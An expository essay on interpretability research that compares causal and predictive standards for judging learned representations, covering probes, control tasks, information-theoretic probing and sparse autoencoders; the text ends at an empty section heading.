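# Judging learned representations by causal structure or by predictive fit

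## What it means to describe a learned representation correctly

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what neural networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Training adjusts a language model's millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and researchers then try to describe what it has learned. They might conclude, for example, that one part of the network carries the grammatical number of the subject and another carries the sentiment of a review. Researchers use two standards to judge whether such a description is correct. One is predictive fit, which requires the description to predict labels, activations or outputs on data that nobody used to build it. The other is causal, and requires that changing the described part of the network has the effects the description implies. The two standards often agree,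 and most of the argument is about cases where a description meets one but not the other.

### Activations, directions and the word "represents"

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. These numbers are called activations, and each belongs to one neuron. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has one list for each position in the text, or roughly one per word. The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked-out words, has 768 numbers per position at every layer.

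A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector $b$ of length one, and the value of the activations $h$ along it is the dot product $\lambda = h^\top b$, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Several directions together span a subspace, and its content is the set of values along them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers turned to directions largely because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

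English verbs in the present tense agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The claim "this direction represents grammatical number" asserts at least that $\lambda$ differs between sentences with singular and plural subjects. Whether it asserts more depends on what the speaker means by "represents". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the uses of the word into three levels. At the first, an internal state carries information about something. At the second, that information is relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later processing could exploit. At the third, the system actually uses it. Format matters at the second level because information can be present but hard to extract. For example, the output of the retina contains the identity of the object in view,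 but no simple weighted sum will extract it. Baker and colleagues don't call any level more correct than the others, since each serves a different kind of research.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding favors the stronger sense of representation and proposes three criteria: the activations bear information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion is needed to explain mistakes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires an internal state that can represent "verb" even when the word is a noun. If bearing information were enough for representation, cells that respond both to faces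 and to electrical outlets that look like faces would correctly represent "face or outlet", and their response to an outlet would not count as an error.

The meaning of "feature" is no more settled. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so their definition includes both standards. Neutral definitions are safer. A representation is a part of the activations that someone takes to carry information about a property, and a feature is the property or variable that a description assigns to that part. Whether the assignment is correct still has to be shown.

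### The network's computation and the process behind the data

Two separate questions arise about a learned representation. The first is whether a description of it matches the network's own computation. The second is whether what the network represents matches the data-generating process, which is the real or simulated process that produced the training data. People often confuse these questions, and the agreement example shows why they should not.

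In "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", a test sentence from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), the verb agrees with "farmer", not "clerks". A network that tracked only the number of the most recent noun could get most ordinary sentences right, but it would get this one wrong. The correct description of the relevant direction in that network would be "number of the most recent noun", even though "number of the subject" fits English grammar. Actual models do better than this crude rule but fall short of the grammar. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that they generally choose the right verb form, even in nested clauses, but do worse as the distance between subject and verb grows.

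Othello-GPT is the standard example for the second question. It is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. The board is part of the process that produced those lists, because it determines which moves are legal. Researchers trained probes (small models that predict a property from a network's activations) that could tell whether each square was black, white or blank, which is evidence that the activations contain a variable from the process behind the data. This leaves the first question open because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, a probe could compute the board from information that Othello-GPT never uses. To answer the first question, the experimenters edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

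The confusion shows up in the vocabulary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a unit inside the network that one can intervene on, while the neighbouring field of causal representation learning studies whether a method can recover the hidden factors in the world that generate the data. They add that the data-generating process implicit in a trained network may differ from the real one.

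### Three rungs of evidence

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels, often pictured as rungs of a ladder, by the kind of information needed to answer them. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens if we set $x$ ourselves. A shop cannot predict the effect of doubling its price from sales records alone, because past price rises happened under different market conditions. Counterfactuals, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, concern what would have happened had things gone differently, such as what Joe would earn had he finished college, given what he earns now. Information from one rung can answer questions on that rung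 and those below it, but not on those above, however much data one collects.

An intervention on a network sets part of its computation to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. Suppose a researcher has found a direction said to encode grammatical number, and has a set of sentences such as "The key next to the counter is" and "The keys next to the counter are".

On the first rung, the researcher runs the sentences through the model, records $\lambda$ for each, and checks whether it separates singular from plural subjects in held-out sentences. If it does, a probe can decode number from this direction, but the model may not use the direction to choose a verb. This is so even if $\lambda$ also predicts the verb, because the subject's number influences both, and they will correlate even if neither affects the other. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of such methods, warns that the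 implications of a successful probe are less obvious than they seem.

On the second rung the researcher changes $\lambda$ and watches the verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural subjects, took its weights as the first direction, erased that direction from the data, trained another probe on what remained, and so on up to eight directions. They then moved the activations across the resulting subspace:

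$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this sets the values in the subspace to zero and should erase number; with $\alpha = 2$ or more it should reverse it. A model that has lost the subject's number should choose correctly between "is" and "are" about 50% of the time, whereas a model that holds the opposite number should be wrong nearly every time. In the most informative condition, with $\alpha = 5$ and changes at every position in layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%, which damage alone would not explain. Hao and Linzen also altered words that have no number, and the model's predictions for those words did not get worse. The same operation on a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8 on average.

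This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subspace to conjugate verbs. It is weaker evidence about where number is encoded, because changing the representation only at the subject's position at layer 8 left 57.5% of verbs correct, and about other kinds of text, because all the sentences followed one template. A failed intervention would have been even weaker evidence. In layers 10 to 12 the method at first had no effect, which might have suggested that those layers had no linear code for number. But Hao and Linzen had trained the probes at the subject's position. When they trained them at the verb's position instead, the intervention at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

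The third rung concerns counterfactuals about a single run. If BERT has completed "The author that admires the teachers" with "is", would it have chosen "are" had it represented the author as plural? One can rerun the same sentence with one value changed, but Joshi and colleagues place most such reruns on the second rung. They argue that a counterfactual also requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while the variable changes. Reruns do seem to remove the obstacle Pearl describes, that nobody can go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already taken it.

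This matters for the example sentence, which shows the subject's number twice, in "author" and in "admires". If the author had been plural, should the trace that "admires" left in the activations change too? For sentences with such a second cue, Hao and Linzen found that editing the subject's position alone did nothing, while editing all positions flipped most verbs across the test set. So the answer, which would apply only to this sentence, depends on which variables one takes the network to have. Causal abstraction supplies those variables by matching the network to a simpler algorithm.

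In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supported. They counted verbs such as "encodes" as strong claims but acknowledged that these may only be convention in the field, so the figure includes loose wording as well as real overreach.

### The inert neuron

A thought experiment from Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, separates the two standards about as cleanly as one could wish. Take a language model that handles English agreement well. Build an exact copy and add a single neuron to one of its layers. The neuron's activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so nothing later in the network receives its value. (Sutter and colleagues go on to use this neuron to fool a causal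 test, which is a further matter.)

Suppose we copy a language model and add a neuron that tracks the gender of a sentence's subject but feeds into no later computation. The copy gives the same output as the original on every input. If $g$ is the neuron's activation and $y$ is the output, then $P(y \mid do(g = v)) = P(y)$ for any value $v$, because setting $g$ cannot affect $y$. But $P(y \mid g) \neq P(y)$, because the subject determines both $g$ and the pronoun the model produces. The model continues "The man ran down the street because" with "he" and the same sentence about a woman with "she". Someone who only observed the network would therefore find that the neuron tracks the subject's gender without error and also predicts the pronoun.

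"This neuron carries the subject's gender" is a correct description by the predictive standard, and no description could score higher. A probe with one weight recovers the gender of every new subject, and the gender is enough to predict the activation exactly. The neuron has no outgoing weights, but that does not affect the score. Observing undisturbed runs cannot refute the further claim that the model uses the neuron to choose pronouns, because that claim changes no prediction about those runs.

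The addition is false by the causal standard, because deleting the neuron changes nothing and switching it from +1 to −1 never changes "she" to "he". Any account of how the model picks pronouns that includes this neuron is wrong to that extent. The neuron can still carry information under this standard. Replacing "man" with "woman" in the input changes its value, so it is an effect of the subject's gender, though it causes nothing itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a representation to result from features of the input and to contribute to the model's behaviour, and the neuron meets only the first condition. In Harding's terms, it satisfies Information and fails Use. It also cannot misrepresent anything to the rest of the model, since a false value would not affect any later step.

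This verdict may not carry over to real networks. Baker and colleagues count a representation as used if it affects another internal subsystem, such as memory, even when behaviour doesn't change at the time. Finding no change in the next word is therefore only partial evidence that a representation is inert, whereas in the thought experiment the wiring guarantees it. Sutter and colleagues say that trained models often contain directions that separate inputs by gender but play no part in the task at hand, though these are less plainly inert than a neuron with no outgoing weights.

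### The two positions

On the predictive view, a description of a network is a hypothesis about regularities, to be kept as long as it holds on new data. This view has a respectable precedent in constructive empiricism, which holds that a scientific theory must get the observable facts right but need not be true about what lies behind them. Researchers can score predictions while the network runs normally on its usual inputs. An intervention, by contrast, depends on the experimenter's choices, such as where the replacement value comes from and how large a change to make, and Joshi and colleagues grant that the measured effect may reflect those choices. The information itself is also often what people need. An engineer adapting a model to a new task, for example, needs the right information in an accessible form, whether or not the original model ever used it.

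On the causal view, we say that part of a network represents grammatical number in order to explain why the network writes "are" rather than "is", and a state that makes no difference to the output cannot explain it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) presents a strong form of this view, that at least in some cases, what an internal state represents is well captured by its causal role as a variable in an abstract model of the computation. Many internal arrangements are compatible with the same observed regularities, and these arrangements can behave alike on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. Repairing a model, or relying on a description in untested conditions, therefore requires knowing what would happen if the described part were different, and observation alone cannot show that.

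## Decoding: what a probe's accuracy shows

The simplest way to apply the predictive standard is to train a probe and measure its accuracy. Barez and colleagues place the method's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested many networks to see whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Very often they could, but it was less clear what this showed, and the objections raised at the time still shape the debate.

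### Training and scoring a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, for part of speech. They used English sentences in which annotators had marked every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the sentences through ELMo with its weights fixed and recorded each word's activation vector $h$ at one layer. They then trained the probe on 39,832 sentences to predict each word's tag from $h$, and scored it on other sentences.

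A linear probe has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per tag, so $Ah + b$ is a list of 45 scores, each a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct tags. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out words for which it gives the correct tag the highest probability. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the accuracy was 97.2%.

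For a property with two values, researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes can also be nonlinear. Hewitt and Liang also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can use combinations of activations that no weighted sum captures, and it reached 97.3% accuracy.

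### From "decodable" to "represented"

Many papers have moved from a number like 97.2% to the claim that the network represents part of speech. Written out, the inference needs four premises:

1. A probe predicts the property from a layer's activations, on new examples, far better than chance.
2. The probe's success is due to the activations and not to what the probe itself learned.
3. The probe picks up the property itself and not something that tends to accompany it.
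4. The network uses the information that the probe picks up.
5. Therefore the network represents the property at that layer.

A probe's accuracy shows only that the activations carry information about the property. That is enough for someone who uses "represents" in this weak sense, but Harding also requires that the model use the information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. In their view, the result supports the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here".

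### How much of the work the probe does

Suppose the activations for a word only identified the word. A large enough probe could still learn from its training data that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb. It would then tag most text correctly, using knowledge of grammar that is in the probe rather than in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

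| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than twenty points on the random ones, so its extra capacity evidently helps with memorising and hardly at all with grammar. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A probe on ELMo's second contextual layer is slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it. A linear probe reached 96.3% even on an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Judging by accuracy alone, one might conclude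 that training taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, but not that it did. Accuracy on random tags can also come partly from the representation, because a random tag is still a function of the word, and the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random tags. This probe had the worst selectivity of those compared, though other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a control task because the answers are random.

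Recent studies adapt the controls to their own material, and the probes often pass. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on sequence tasks such as parity, where the network must track whether a count is odd or even. Accuracy on parity was at least 99.97% with the true labels and within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline with labels shuffled between sequences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe might be detecting only how early a state comes. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

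*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring the probe's effort directly. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, each tag would take $-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$ bits, which is small when the probe predicts the tag well. But Bob has no trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

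In the version that they call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any model. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. With $K$ possible tags, $n_1$ tags in the first block and $S$ blocks in all, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

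where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. A simple regularity shows up after a few examples and makes every later block cheap. A list of arbitrary facts keeps on costing bits, because each new word brings a tag that nobody could have predicted. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly, and the two gave similar results.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a modest gap. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At layer 0, which holds word vectors without any context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was still longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" at this layer for eight of the ten probe designs they tried. That seems a little harsh,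 because the random tags really are more predictable there. A word's random tag depends on the word alone, whereas whether "love" is a noun or a verb depends on context. Accuracy doesn't measure how hard the tags are to learn. Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In another part-of-speech test, randomising ELMo's weights above the word vectors lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

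### Information in principle and information within reach

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought the worry about powerful probes was misconceived. If probing asks how much information a layer has about a property, the natural measure is mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

that is, the number of bits by which knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$. A probe's average loss can never fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives an underestimate of the information, and the best probe gives the smallest underestimate. One should therefore use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and a probe that found the information, since it could not have predicted the tags from activations that lacked it.

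The next step in the argument undermines the use of probes to measure information. If a network is injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same activations, one can in principle run it backwards and recover the sentence $S$ from the activations $R$. Processing cannot add information about the parts of speech $T$, so running the network forwards gives $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$ and running it backwards gives $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$. The two quantities are therefore equal, which shows without a probe that the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does.

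Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to be identical. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it, under mild conditions, for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design used by GPT models but not by BERT. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights will almost surely miss. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, then shows that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the measure-zero set. The team also compared around five billion pairs of prompts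 and found no collisions, and their inversion algorithm recovered every test prompt exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small.

The theorem covers untrained networks. An untrained transformer therefore has as much information about part of speech, in this sense, as a trained one, so whatever training adds must be something else.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a better candidate. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to an ordinary reader. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

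$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when given $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, their difference is mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the difference measures what a linear probe can extract. Computation can then increase it without adding information, just as decryption makes a message readable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable.

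Pimentel and colleagues themselves asked for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", and their experiments show why it is needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever the context. In six of eleven languages, the estimated information about part of speech was slightly lower for BERT. If injectivity holds, the true amount cannot be lower, because one can recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText vector. Real probes learn from limited data, so even these estimates measured how hard the information was to extract. For dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

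I find the reply convincing, and it requires revising the premise about the probe's own work. The only amount of information in a layer that doesn't depend on the choice of probe is the amount that was already in the input. Researchers reporting a probing result should therefore state which kind of probe can extract the property, and from how much data. Linear probes are a sensible default, because a transformer's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, and because they test for the accessible format that Baker and colleagues require at their second level of representation. The same question about complexity arises for alignment maps, which match parts of a network to the variables of an algorithm. When a probe fails, the information may still be there. Nikolaou and colleagues say so explicitly, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to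 computing the input efficiently.

### When the probe tracks a correlate

Suppose a layer encodes the grammatical number of the most recent noun but not the subject's. A researcher trains a probe to predict the subject's number on a corpus where each is plural half the time and the two match in 95% of sentences. The probe can do no better than predict the number of the most recent noun, which gives 95% accuracy on held-out sentences from the same corpus. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences where the two are independent, with as many like "the farmer near the clerks" as like "the farmer near the clerk", and its accuracy falls to 50%. Retraining the probe on these sentences would not help, because the layer doesn't encode the subject's number.

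None of the safeguards described so far would have caught this. Held-out data from the same corpus contain the same correlation. Selectivity would be high, because a probe cannot memorise tags for thousands of words from a layer that holds a single bit. Description length would be short, because encoding the subject's number takes about 0.29 bits per sentence given the most recent noun, instead of 1, and a probe learns the rule behind this saving almost at once. The layer does carry 0.71 bits of information about the subject's number, but only as long as the two nouns agree as often as they do in this corpus. The only warning sign is that the probe is wrong on every sentence where the nouns disagree.

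Real layers often encode both properties, and a probe can then mix them. Klein (2026) gives a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let the target $T$ and a correlated nuisance $N$ each be 0 or 1. One probe's score is just $T$, while another probe adds a fraction of the nuisance and scores, say, $T + 0.5N$. Both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the second score changes whenever $N$ changes, even if $T$ stays the same.

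Klein trained probes on two language models to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, using data in which opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes statistically tied with the most accurate one, the rewriting moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures rest on a small sample, since two AI judges accepted only 41% of the 210 edited pairs. Three other settings used more edits, and in two of them equally accurate probes again differed several-fold in their sensitivity to the feature they were not meant to detect.

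The cause was mostly the probes' training data. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but when Klein sampled the training data so that self-reference correlated with negative sentiment, the probes picked up the correlation. When the training data had no such correlation, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. Selecting probes by their accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagree also helped, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy. Klein concludes that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe ignores a particular nuisance, not that probes are invalid, and says researchers should name the likely nuisances and test for them.

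*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found no such mixing. Linear probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all the others. Probes can score this way only if the concepts are roughly independent in the test data, so this result is consistent with Klein's. It shows that linear probes can separate concepts cleanly, but it provides little evidence about concepts that usually occur together.

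### Decodable information that the network does not need

A probe might read the right property from an accessible format without showing anything about how the network does its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network choose among the three answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense.

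For one recurrent design, the probe identified tense with 82.79% accuracy in networks trained without variation in tense and 82.93% in the others, where guessing gives 50%. If networks kept only what their task required, the probe should have done worse on the networks trained without that variation. The results for the grammatical number of the subject and object were similar. The test words that signalled each property did not appear in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised them.

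Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With the same design and the full training data, accuracy for tense was 82.48% with these vectors and 61.4% with random ones. But even with random vectors, the probe did about as well whether or not tense had varied in training (63.07% and 63.75%). In an artificial version of the task, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance although it had no bearing on the answer.

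The design has some gaps. Automatic rules picked out the past-tense sentences, and those rules matched the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. This is less of a problem in the artificial task, where the researchers controlled exactly where each letter went. The experiment also shows that the networks did not need tense for their training task, but it does not show that they ignored tense when they met a present-tense sentence. Ravichander and colleagues still see a use for probes when the aim is to learn what information a later user could draw on, as when an engineer uses a probe as a monitor.

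Researchers responded with removal experiments such as amnesic probing, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as deleting the decodable direction and measuring the change in performance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output. Switching off components that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse. The output stayed the same in three of the four sets of results and changed in a quarter of cases in the fourth. Switching off components that mattered only to the output changed the output every time and hardly moved the probe's score. Switching off components that fed both changed the output in 17% to 78% of cases. A probe can therefore rely on some of the same components as the model's output, but the overlap varies widely, and the probe's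 accuracy doesn't show how large it is.

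## Reconstruction: judging features by how well they fit activations

Researchers can use a probe only to look for a property chosen in advance. When they don't know what a network has learned, they need a method that generates candidate features automatically, and since 2023 many have used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training selects features for their predictive fit, meaning how well they reconstruct the activations, and researchers then cite that fit as evidence that the features are real.

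### The autoencoder and its objective

Researchers developed the method because they were dissatisfied with neurons as units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things was the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does limited harm when few features are active at once.

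If that is right, a dictionary of directions should exist from which a few entries at a time add up to any activation vector $h$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The encoder computes how active each feature is ($z_j$), and the function $f$ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its activity and adds up the results. Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 features to reconstruct vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

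Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\, \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| \,\right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs set the number of active features directly. TopK, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest values of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

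### How researchers score the features

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction keeps what the network needs. Researchers replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ in the running network and see how much worse it predicts text. They compare this with the damage from replacing $h$ with zeros:

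$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\hat{h}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{h}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The score is then 0.97, which seems excellent, but the rise from 3.0 to 3.2 could be a serious loss of ability. Replacing the activations is an intervention, so the score is partly causal. But the intervention replaces the whole vector at once, so the score cannot show whether the description of any single feature is accurate.

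Language models write those descriptions because 73,728 features are too many to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder and gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which each feature was most active. The model wrote a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model, the judge, then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify that half. The judge's accuracy is the feature's score. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the judge predicts the feature's activation word by word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

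The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass because it uses random passages for comparison. A feature that responds only to "plaintiff" would score well under the description "legal terms", because random web text seldom contains legal terms. A high score is also evidence only of association, the first of Pearl's rungs. Joshi and colleagues write in their survey of methods that such a description predicts when the feature activates without confirming its causal role.

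### Why a good fit leaves the features open

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_j$, and let $M$ be any invertible $m \times m$ matrix. Replace the feature values $z$ by $Mz$ and the dictionary $W$ by $WM^{-1}$. Then

$$\hat{h}' = b_{\text{dec}} + (WM^{-1})(Mz) = b_{\text{dec}} + Wz = \hat{h}$$

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}' \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The remixing can change every feature in the dictionary while the reconstruction stays exactly the same. The two dictionaries therefore have the same explained variance. They also have the same loss recovered, because the rest of the network receives the same vector in both cases.

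The sparsity penalty distinguishes between sets of features that reconstruct activations equally well. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and an input activates only the first, with strength 3. The penalty is then $3\lambda$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives $e_1 = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $e_2 = (d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Reconstructing the same activation vector now requires both features, each at strength 2.12, so the penalty rises to $4.24\lambda$. If the original features usually occur one at a time, training will favor them.

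But suppose the two features always occur together, each at strength 3. The original pair now has a penalty of $6\lambda$, whereas $e_1$ alone reproduces the vector with a penalty of $4.24\lambda$, so training will push toward the merged feature. The learned dictionary therefore depends on which things occur together in the text as well as on how the network encodes them. It also depends on $\lambda$ and the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses, and on the random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. They add that the mathematics of sparse dictionaries predicts this, since under weak conditions the problem has no unique solution. This is a special case of a general result that nobody can recover hidden variables from observations without further assumptions.

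Even if the features aren't unique in principle, training might still find the right ones in practice, so Korznikov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

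In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Dictionaries with the same fit therefore differed about fivefold in how many true features they recovered. A score of 0.71 is not a very good fit, since the right features with the right strengths would reproduce these vectors exactly. Autoencoders on real networks often do better, and the best one in the same paper reached 0.85. But on a real network, nobody knows the best attainable score or which features should be there.

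### Dead salmon and random networks

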